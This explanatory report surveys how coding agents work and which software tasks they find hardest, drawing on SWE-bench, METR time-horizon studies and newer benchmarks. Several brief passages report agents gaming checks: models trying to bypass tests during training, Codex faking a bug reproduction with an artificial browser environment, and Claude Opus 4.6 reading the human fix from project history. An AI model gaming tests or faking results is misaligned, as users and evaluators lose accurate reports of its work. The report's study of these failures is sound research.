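# Which Kinds of Software Engineering Are Hardest for Language Models to Automate

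## How coding agents work and how their abilities are measured

Coding agents are language models that work in a loop, reading files, writing code, running commands and responding to the results. They now do a growing share of the work of specifying, writing, testing and maintaining software. Without help, the best agents finish programming tasks that take a human expert many hours. But an agent may finish a task that takes an expert a day and still fail at a different kind of task that takes an hour.

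Five kinds of work are reputed to be hard to automate: systems with little precedent; performance-critical code, which has to run fast as well as correctly; safety-critical code, whose failure can kill or injure people; work from an unclear specification (the statement of what a program must do); and design work whose quality is not captured by tests. Software engineering also includes testing, code review, migration between languages and refactoring (rewriting working code to make it easier to maintain), as Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*. They grade tasks by how much of the code a change touches, how hard the reasoning is and how much a human steps in. A task can rank high on one measure and low on another; a refactoring, for example, may need little hard reasoning but affect a whole project.

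### One routine task, step by step

A real bug report from Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, concerns a login function, `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, that queries the database even when there is no username to look up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes both the report and the human fix. An agent might work on the bug as follows.

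The model first requests a search for the function's name, which turns up `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, and opens the file. If the function receives no username, it looks for a substitute under another name, because some sites log people in by email address. It then queries the database, even if it has found neither. The model writes a two-line guard that returns immediately if the username or password is missing, puts it at the top of the function, and runs Django's existing login tests. Some fail because sites that use email addresses pass no username, so the guard rejects their users. The model reads the error, moves the guard below the line that looks for the substitute, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a short message describing the change.

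In a coding agent, the model takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a final message, which ends the turn. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt grows at every step, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness replaces the history with a shorter version when the prompt exceeds a set length.

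A good harness can raise an agent's score as much as a better model can. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, improved from 62.3% to 70.2% on a set of bug-fixing tasks with a custom harness. The effect is not always so large. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found only minor differences when it ran three models on its new task set under both its old and new evaluation software.

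The model chooses the agent's next step, and older models had an obvious weakness in making that choice. In the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs by cause. In 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32 failures, although it gave up too early in 16.

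### Two kinds of training

In pretraining, a model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, across an enormous body of text that includes code. Public repositories supply much of the code. Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that current models have trained on the best-known Python projects, including their later changes and bug reports. To predict the next line of a Django file well, a model has to learn much of what a Django programmer knows, such as function names and the usual order of steps.

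Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a verifier, the program that decides whether an agent's work passes, accepts or rejects each attempt. In coding, the verifier is usually a set of hidden tests. Training then rewards accepted attempts by adjusting the model's parameters so that the choices made in them become more likely. This requires an automatic way to check solutions, but no example solutions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The method also has a built-in risk, because a program that passes the tests without solving the problem earns the same reward as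 one that solves it. Scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure is known as reward hacking.

### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a verifier. SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the usual pattern for coding agents. Its tasks are bug reports and feature requests that open-source projects had already resolved, each paired with the project's code from before the fix. The agent gets the report and the old code, but not the tests. Some of the tests failed before the human fix and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. In the Django case, the first group would check that a missing username triggers no query, and the second would catch the misplaced guard. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

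Evaluators also have to prevent agents from looking up the answers. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI gives its agents no network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

An agent's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. A single-try score, often written pass@1, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. A several-try score counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, at least one of k would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and an agent with p = 0.5 would reach 94% in four tries. Real agents gain less, because their failures cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded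 on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If it passed the inconsistent ones half the time, its single-try score would be 50% and its four-try score only about 65%. Someone also has to pick out the attempt that worked, which is easy with the hidden tests but much harder without them. Brand and Denain prefer the single-try score because it is closer to what a user gets.

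Partial credit can also be misleading. An agent that passes 90 of 100 tests on each of ten tasks has a mean score of 90% but has completed none of them. SWE-bench avoids this by giving no partial credit. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, such as training a model to the lowest possible error, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold at human performance and counted anything worse as a failure.

### SWE-bench Verified and why it stopped working

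From August 2024 until early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for new models. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair or ambiguous, so software developers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three developers on each task, and OpenAI kept 500.

The remaining tasks were mostly small. Brand and Denain report that 87% were bug fixes and 9% were feature requests. All came from twelve Python projects, and nearly half came from Django. Annotators judged that an engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour, and that only three tasks would take more than four hours. The human fixes for the under-15-minute tasks changed five lines on average. A high score was good evidence that an agent could fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known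 Python code, but weak evidence that it could do many other kinds of software work.

The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the issue report never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore flawed, and an agent that solved all the others but none of these would score roughly 84%. The leading agents were already within a few points of that. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, but they had inspected 40 of the hard cases by hand, while OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of its 138.

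Contamination, the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data, made the remaining differences even harder to interpret. Given a short hint, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix from memory, including the file and the function, although it put the guard a few lines too high, where it would lock out people who log in by email. On another Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 supplied it anyway, and its written reasoning included the Django version that had introduced it. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming or better recall. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

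OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the same thing happened faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were then judged broken in an audit. Some broken tests reject correct work, but others check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which is how models can score above 70%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Even fair tests check only how code behaves, not whether a project would accept it. METR (2026) put that question to the maintainers of three of the twelve projects.

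### The time horizon

A percentage score cannot rise much further once agents solve most of the tasks, and 80% on one benchmark has no clear relation to 80% on another. Kwa and colleagues instead proposed measuring an agent's time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that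 this is the case for 29% of METR's 228 tasks. One of the shortest tasks is to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write the script. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from five minutes to ten counts as the same distance as going from five hours to ten. The formula simplifies to

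p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the ratio is 1 and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions.

Suppose two engineers finish a task in 40 and 90 minutes. The geometric mean is √(40 × 90), or 60 minutes. Now take an agent whose fitted curve has h = 60 minutes and β = 1:

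| Human time for the task | t/h | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1/4 | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% |

Its 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives almost the same horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 and 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so a model with a one-hour horizon could still fail one time in five on jobs of 10 to 15 minutes. Horizons measure how long tasks take people, not agents, which are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

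The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set. Small choices can also change a result substantially. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, drops from about 12 hours to 7 when METR leaves out the few tasks it has published. Even counting that model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowers its 50% horizon to nine hours, because the better record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper.

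Multiplying human time by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is steadier than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Horizons are still growing quickly, so METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update.

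METR acknowledges that its older tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that a program can score them. The people it timed were also new to the code, like a fresh hire or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take someone who knows the project about 7 to 24 minutes.

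Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. In failed runs, agents seemed to struggle when they had to seek out information they had not been given, or when they lacked clear feedback during the task, such as a failing test, about whether they were succeeding.

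## Why routine code is expected to be easier: training data, feedback and clear goals

Missing information and poor feedback also figure in the usual argument for why routine code should be easier to automate than other software work. The argument has four premises:

1. Models do best on work that resembles their training data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves models most at work that a program can check automatically and quickly.
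3. An agent needs a goal stated well enough to act on.
4. Routine code has all three advantages, and each hard kind of work lacks at least one.

Most writers rely mainly on one premise. The choice matters, because the premises disagree about which work is hard.

### Familiar code

Pretraining gives a model the most practice on the code people write most often. Brodsky interviewed Alex Gu, lead author on *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, for *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* Gu thinks rare languages and specialized libraries require "extrapolating to unseen data and domains", which is often harder than repeating code like the training data. Gu and colleagues cite a model that solved 83% of a set of short exercises in Python but only 27% in D, a much less common language. A model's mistakes can also reflect its training data. When asked for a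 proof in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, OpenAI's o3-mini used the syntax of Lean 3, an older and incompatible version. Gu and colleagues suspect that most models have seen far more Lean 3.

Those results are for models from early 2025 or before, writing code in one go. A coding agent can read a library's documentation, run the compiler and correct its own syntax. Even without those steps, stronger models already avoided some errors. Google's Gemma 3 27B used notation that Triton, a language for graphics processors, does not allow, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 did not make that mistake.

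There is no agreed way to measure how closely a task resembles a model's training data. A new kind of database is unfamiliar as a whole, but it consists largely of loops, sorted lists and file operations that a model has seen many times. If people treat an agent's failure as proof that the task was unfamiliar, no result can count against the premise that familiar tasks are easier. Testing that premise requires a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds, such as the amount of public code in a language.

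### Work that a program can check

A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only seconds to check. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Five properties make checking easy: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Fixing a bug that has good tests meets the first four. Making a program faster also meets the fifth, because solutions can be ranked by running time.

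To practice a task, a model must also be able to start over and make many attempts, according to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). Restoring the old code resets a bug-fixing task, but nobody can repeatedly recreate a real outage at a bank. The supply of tasks that meet these conditions has grown quickly. In March 2025, Gu and colleagues found that existing collections of runnable projects offered only a few thousand tasks, all in Python. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) describes a collection of 51,000 tasks, though most of these are also in Python.

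Model developers may not train on a task even if it is easy to check. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), a model-written account of a talk, posted by Karpathy, gives a rough formula that multiplies checkability by training attention, data coverage and economic value. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula implies that an easily checked task can remain hard for models if one of the other factors is near zero. Writing code in an obscure company's billing language might be an example.

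*What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts automatic checks with learned judges, which are models that grade other models and can be flattered or fooled. Models can't flatter a test suite, but Gu and colleagues cite studies in which models tried to bypass the tests during reinforcement learning. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asks how much improvement on automatically graded work will carry over to other tasks. If most of it does, work that is hard to check will also become easier, and this premise will be little help in predicting which kinds of software lag behind.

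Checks also help training more when the model is already familiar with the kind of problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common training method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem with each other. If they all fail, the model learns nothing from them. In a batch of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97% if each attempt has a one-in-five chance, but under 2% if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The paper notes that rewards are especially scarce in domains that a model has not seen before. Similarly, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models, which had strong pretraining in mathematics and science, learned general skills in those subjects even from scarce examples and unreliable rewards. On graph problems, where they lacked that preparation, they soon stopped improving.

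Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can make up for missing knowledge. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts, which suggests that the training mainly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites an opposing result, in which a model solved problems after prolonged training that its base version had not solved even with many attempts. If training can teach a model new solutions, enough practice could make up for a lack of examples. Otherwise, good tests will do little for truly unfamiliar software.

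### Feedback during the work

A check can also help an agent after training by showing it what to fix next. In *What's Easy Now?*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that this feedback may matter more than the model's unaided ability. Brooker gives the example of a circuit that computes square roots, although neither of its two main parts can do so alone. One part squares a voltage. The other, an amplifier, adjusts its output until the square of that output matches the input, which makes the output the input's square root. Similarly, a language model that often makes mistakes can produce correct code if a compiler or a test exposes each mistake.

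Brooker's "feedback loop hypothesis" is that, in the long term, agents will find tasks with effective feedback easy and tasks without it hard. Brooker therefore expects the storage engine inside a database to become easier for agents than a website, although many people think of system software as harder. A storage engine has a fairly simple specification. It must respond to a fixed set of commands, never lose saved data and eventually answer every request. With the right tools, an agent could test its work against that specification without a person. A website has to be pleasant to use, and only people can judge that, slowly and inconsistently.

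Wei, by contrast, uses a website as an example of software that takes years to write but that any layperson can quickly check. A visitor can see at once whether a photo-sharing site loads pictures, but not whether a new layout will confuse its users. Even a one-minute check by a person is too slow for training runs with many thousands of attempts.

Brooker argues from engineering experience, not from a measured comparison, and the example of storage engines complicates the argument. Storage engines run many operations at once, and Brooker says that agents are poor at such concurrent programs because errors can silently corrupt data. Storage engines will become easy only if someone builds simulators and other tools that expose these errors quickly. Brooker also limits the prediction to software on the scale of storage engines such as RocksDB or InnoDB, and expects a complete database such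 as PostgreSQL to remain harder for the foreseeable future.

Feedback must also come from a reliable source. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a video in which OpenAI's Codex appeared to reproduce a bug. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake it. Even without faking anything, an agent that writes its own tests can produce misleading feedback if it misunderstands the task, because the tests can be based on the same misunderstanding.

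### Clear goals

Tests are of little use until someone has decided what the program should do. In a letter in The Batch (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a coding loop in which an agent starts with a product specification and, optionally, a dataset for measuring the result. Gu and colleagues explain that specifications fall short because English is less precise than code. A request therefore leaves some decisions open, and a longer program involves more of them. The model makes these decisions as it writes the code, often without reporting them.

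Their example comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user asked for a way to load data from a new file format. Developers who add a format normally write code both to read it and to save data in it. The models wrote only the code to read it, missing the unwritten requirement to support saving.

Detailed instructions seem to help. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) tested agents on building command-line tools from scratch. Documentation averaged 11,728 characters for the hardest projects and 4,501 for the easy ones. According to the paper, the longer documentation provided a "specification dividend" that offset a significant part of the extra difficulty. The effects of project size and documentation length are hard to separate, however, because larger projects also had longer documentation.

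Agents can still fail when the goal is clear. *SWE-AGI* (2026) gave agents 22 tasks with explicit specifications and human-validated tests. The leading agents reliably solved all the easy tasks but did much worse on the medium and hard ones. In many of the failures, the program passed most of the tests but mishandled a few unusual inputs or ran too slowly.

Not every detail needs to be written down, either. Gu and colleagues point out that an academic's website should obviously list publications, but the owner has to decide whether it shows a grade average. A model trained on thousands of academic websites can include the list without being told, so the owner only has to specify whether to show the grades. Familiarity can therefore make up for an incomplete request, and a short prompt that is adequate for a common product may be far too vague for a new one.

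### Does routine code have all three advantages?

"Routine" work is more usefully defined as work whose method an experienced engineer knows before starting. If it simply meant work that is familiar, easy to check and clearly specified, the fourth premise would be true by definition and have no predictive value. Much work with a known method lacks at least one of those three advantages.

Routine work inside a company is often unfamiliar to a model because it may rely on in-house functions and conventions that never appeared in public code. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), Gu says that "every company's code base is kind of different and unique". Other routine jobs lack good feedback. Gu and colleagues describe models that set up a group of servers on Amazon's cloud and confused two kinds of permission, which gave one role more access than it needed. The servers can run normally with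 that mistake, so a test of whether they work would not reveal it. Karpathy describes an agent that matched payments to user accounts by email address, although customers may pay with one address and log in with another. Taking payments is a standard part of web programming, but a simple test that used one address for both would miss this error.

The argument also leaves out size. Gu and colleagues list nine challenges that cut across the different kinds of software work. Several fit the premises:

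- **Familiarity:** rare languages and specialized libraries, and libraries that change from version to version.
- **Clear goals:** collaboration with people, who often give vague specifications.
- **Familiarity and feedback together:** tasks that need very difficult reasoning, such as large concurrent programs, which are rare in training data and give few signs of progress.

Three more challenges mainly concern size: planning a long project, working with more code than fits in the context window, and understanding how the parts of a large code base fit together. The remaining two challenges are poor benchmarks and poor use of tools. The complaint that most AI coding systems do not use tools is out of date, since current agents run commands throughout a task.

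Al-Haque and Johnson provide evidence that the size of a coding task affects whether a language model can solve it. They analyzed attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, at 45,769 tasks that mostly involved Python projects. Qwen solved half of the tasks on every attempt and a third of them on none. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict which tasks Qwen would solve at least once. The most useful predictors were how large and scattered the correct change was and how large and complex the project was. Given one solved and one unsolved task, the statistical model used these predictors to identify the solved one 86% of the time. Using only the wording of the task, it did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the wording to the other predictors made almost no difference.

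Clear goals may still matter, because the researchers measured features of grammar, such as pronouns per sentence, and a grammatically simple request can still omit a requirement. A wording feature was among the five largest influences in 70% of cases for tasks of middling difficulty, compared with 7% for the hardest tasks. All the tasks also had public code, a written description and tests, so the three advantages varied relatively little. Even with those advantages, an agent can be almost certain to succeed at one task and very unlikely to succeed at another. Some of the tasks it never solved may be broken, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench, but that would not explain why scattered changes in large projects fail so often.

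### What each premise predicts

Every premise implies that boilerplate, the standard code that programmers repeat with small changes, should be easy, but their implications for other kinds of work differ. The ratings below are judgments of how difficult a typical job of each kind would be, based on each premise alone.

| Kind of work | Familiarity | Speed of feedback | Clarity of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
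| Boilerplate | High: easy | Fast: easy | High: easy |
| Novel system | Low: hard | Mixed, as tests may not exist yet: moderate | Mixed, as the design changes during the work: moderate |
| Performance-critical code | Low: hard | Fast, once a benchmark exists: easy | High: easy |
| Safety-critical code | Fairly low, as much of it is private: hard | Slow for rare failures: hard | High, if the requirements are written out: easy |
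| Unclear specification | Often high: easy | Slow, as a person must respond: hard | Low: hard |

Researchers can't tell from success at boilerplate which explanation is right. They could test the explanations better by changing one property of a task and keeping the others fixed. For example, they could give agents the same specification and tests in a common language and a rare one, remove a benchmark from an optimization task, or delete details from a clear request. The remedy also depends on the cause. More examples should help if the model is unfamiliar with the kind of code, better tests if feedback is poor, and better specifications or more questions to the user if goals are unclear.

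Everyday experience usually mixes the explanations. Ng (2026), in *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, ranks four kinds of work from most to least accelerated:

1. **Frontend**, the part of a website that users see. Agents know the popular languages and frameworks well and can check their work in a browser.
2. **Backend**, the part that stores and supplies data. Unusual cases can cause subtle bugs, such as a corrupted database that only occasionally returns wrong results.
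3. **Infrastructure**, which keeps a service running reliably for many users. Models know less about the tradeoffs, and finding good answers takes a period of experiment.
4. **Research**, much of which consists of forming ideas and interpreting results rather than coding.

Familiarity and feedback both get worse further down Ng's ranking, so it cannot be used to separate their effects. The ranking describes current work and Brooker's prediction about websites concerns the long term, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Ng puts frontend first only if someone supplies the design or polish does not matter, and says that models are still weak at visual design, the part of the job where Brooker expects feedback to remain poor.

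Performance-critical code best distinguishes the explanations, because few people write it but its speed is easy to measure. Gu and colleagues list finding performance optimizations among the hardest tasks for AI, because such work is rare in training data and often gives little sign of progress. Brooker, writing 14 months later, says that agents are great at performance work where good benchmarks exist. Models improved in the meantime, but the two accounts also emphasize different parts of the job. Timing the code shows whether a finished change helped, but not which algorithm to try or whether a half-finished design is on the right track.

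AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system from 2023, shows that quick, exact measurement can take a machine past the best published human work in an unfamiliar area without leading it to the best solution. It searched for fast ways to sort lists of three to five items, using low-level instructions that few programmers write by hand, and found the best programs then known. Gu and colleagues recount that a person soon wrote a shorter and faster one. Two other researchers later built a search method that beat both and ran about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev.

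Even measuring speed can be hard. Code that sorts a short list is easy to test, but a web browser must be fast on millions of different pages. Gu and colleagues list choosing representative measurements as one of the main difficulties in speeding up a program like Chrome, whose JavaScript engine became 20 times faster through coordinated changes to many of its parts.

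## Novel systems and unfamiliar languages

If agents depend on having seen similar code, they should fail most often at novel software. But people use "novel" for at least four different things:

- **Unseen code of a familiar kind.** The model has never seen this particular project or task, but it has seen many like it. An example is adding discount codes to a company's private online shop.
- **A rare language or library.** The problem may be ordinary, but little public code exists in the language that the agent has to use.
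- **A known kind of system, built again from nothing.** The world already has compilers, databases and video converters, and the agent has to write another one, starting from an empty folder.
- **A new design or algorithm.** Nobody has made it before, so there is no example to learn from.

An agent can often handle a private project by applying common methods to new files, but there may be no existing method to apply to a truly new algorithm. How well an agent handles one kind of novelty is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle the others, and several of the best-known tests combine two kinds.

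### Private code and newly written tasks

SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI first recommended and later rejected, provides the main evidence on private code. The data company Scale AI built it from 1,865 bug fixes and new features in 41 projects. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), 731 of the tasks come from 11 public projects and 276 from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI holds back the other 858. The public projects use licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Scale AI expected this to deter companies from training on the code, but only the startups' code is inaccessible to them. The tasks are fairly large, with human solutions that change 107 lines in four files on average.

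In September 2025, the two leading models did worse on the private code than on the public code. GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Scores have since risen a great deal. The table shows the four models that Scale AI has run on both sets with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. The public scores come from the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The private scores come from a copy of Scale AI's results made in September 2026 by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

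| Model | Public code | Private code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The best private score nearly tripled in a year, from 17.8% to 51.5%. Private tasks are still harder for these models. The margin of error on the private scores is about six points, so the difference for Claude Opus 4.6 may be due to chance, but the differences for the other three models are too large for that.

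The much larger gaps between some older models' public and private scores are misleading. GPT-5 now scores 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the private one. Its public score was about 23% at launch, and its private score has not changed since, so Scale AI probably reran the model on the public tasks only. Scale AI ran some entries with a limit of 50 steps and others with a limit of 250, which could account for much of the rise.

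Even the gaps in the table do not measure unfamiliarity alone, because the two sets contain different projects and startup code may be harder for other reasons, such as thin documentation. The public scores may also be too high. Morph describes a user's test in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-SWE-agent, exploited the project's history, which contained the human fix, on 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers of mini-SWE-agent closed that loophole in March 2026, but Scale AI has not said which version it used. Nobody has published scores on the startups' code for the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in September 2026 with its developer's own harness.

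DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, also guards against recall. Datacurve had the 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 active open-source projects and never contributed the solutions to those projects. Epoch AI explains that agents work without internet access, and that a hand-written verifier checks what the program does, not how the agent wrote it.

One DeepSWE task, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, asks the agent to extend the notation for taking part of a list in ABS, a small programming language, so that `value[start:end:step]` can pick out, for example, every second item. The feature is new to ABS, but Python has had it for decades. Many of the other tasks are similar. According to entrpi's *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, 34 of them involve interpreters, compilers and other language tools, and ask for features such as default arguments. DeepSWE therefore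 tests models on new tasks of a familiar kind, in projects they may well have seen.

The leading models do well on DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that when the benchmark launched in May 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved none, although it scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat suggests that models like Haiku scored too high on older benchmarks because those were easier and perhaps contaminated.

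Difficulty is probably the larger part of that explanation. DeepSWE's instructions are shorter than SWE-Bench Pro's, and its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code. GPT-5.4 scored 59% on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and 56% on DeepSWE, whose solutions it could not have seen. If it had solved most of the older tasks from memory, its score should have fallen much further. The comparison is rough, because about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, but it is evidence against the idea that strong agents mainly repeat old solutions.

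### A language with little public code

*SWE-AGI*, the benchmark of 22 clearly specified systems, required agents to write every program in MoonBit, a young language that is largely absent from training data. The tasks included a decoder for zip files, a reader for web pages and a solver for logic problems. *SWE-AGI* estimates that each would take an experienced developer weeks or months. All of these programs exist in other languages, but MoonBit mostly lacked them, so agents had to build known kinds of systems from scratch in a rare language.

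For each task, the agent received the official standard, a fixed list of functions to implement and 10% of the tests. It could submit its program any number of times, and after each submission the evaluator reported whether the program had passed the hidden tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks: all six easy ones, all eight medium ones and five of the eight hard ones. It spent an average of 1.7 hours on each hard task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15, including two of the three that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. Between them, the two agents solved every task except writing a program that reads JavaScript code. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the logic solver task by only 17 of 4,312 tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, failed the JavaScript task after working on it for 42 hours, though it passed 97.7% of the tests.

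Every task used the same language, so the language's rarity cannot explain why agents solved all the small systems but only some of the large ones. The hard tasks also required agents to keep track of more code. On those tasks, 65% of GPT-5.2-Codex's recorded actions were reading code and 21% were writing it.

The MoonBit agents did far better than the model that struggled with short exercises in D, another uncommon language, but they could compile and test their code and try again, which that model could not do. MoonBit also suits agents unusually well because it compiles hundreds of packages in about a second and its compiler catches many mistakes, such as an unhandled case, before the program runs. The sample code in the paper looks a lot like Rust, a popular language, so the agents may have been able to apply much of what they had learned about Rust.

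The benchmark did not test the agents on the same 22 tasks in Python or Rust, so it does not measure how many more they would have solved in a common language. A language's rarity may still be a serious problem for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 43.6% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9%. Yet Opus solved all six easy MoonBit tasks and Sonnet solved none, although Sonnet's programs passed 76% of the tests on average. This gap may come as much from the difficulty of building a complete program as from the language, but it suggests that models with similar scores on familiar projects can differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar ones.

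### Whole programs rebuilt from nothing

ProgramBench leaves more of the design to the agent. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard took 200 open-source programs, compiled them, and removed the source code and tests. The agent gets the compiled program and its user documentation. It can run the program as often as it likes but cannot read its machine code or use the internet. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, and it can choose the language and structure.

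In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used another agent to write the hidden tests. The agent ran each original program on many inputs and recorded the results, such as the text the program printed and the files it created. The original programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a database, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million.

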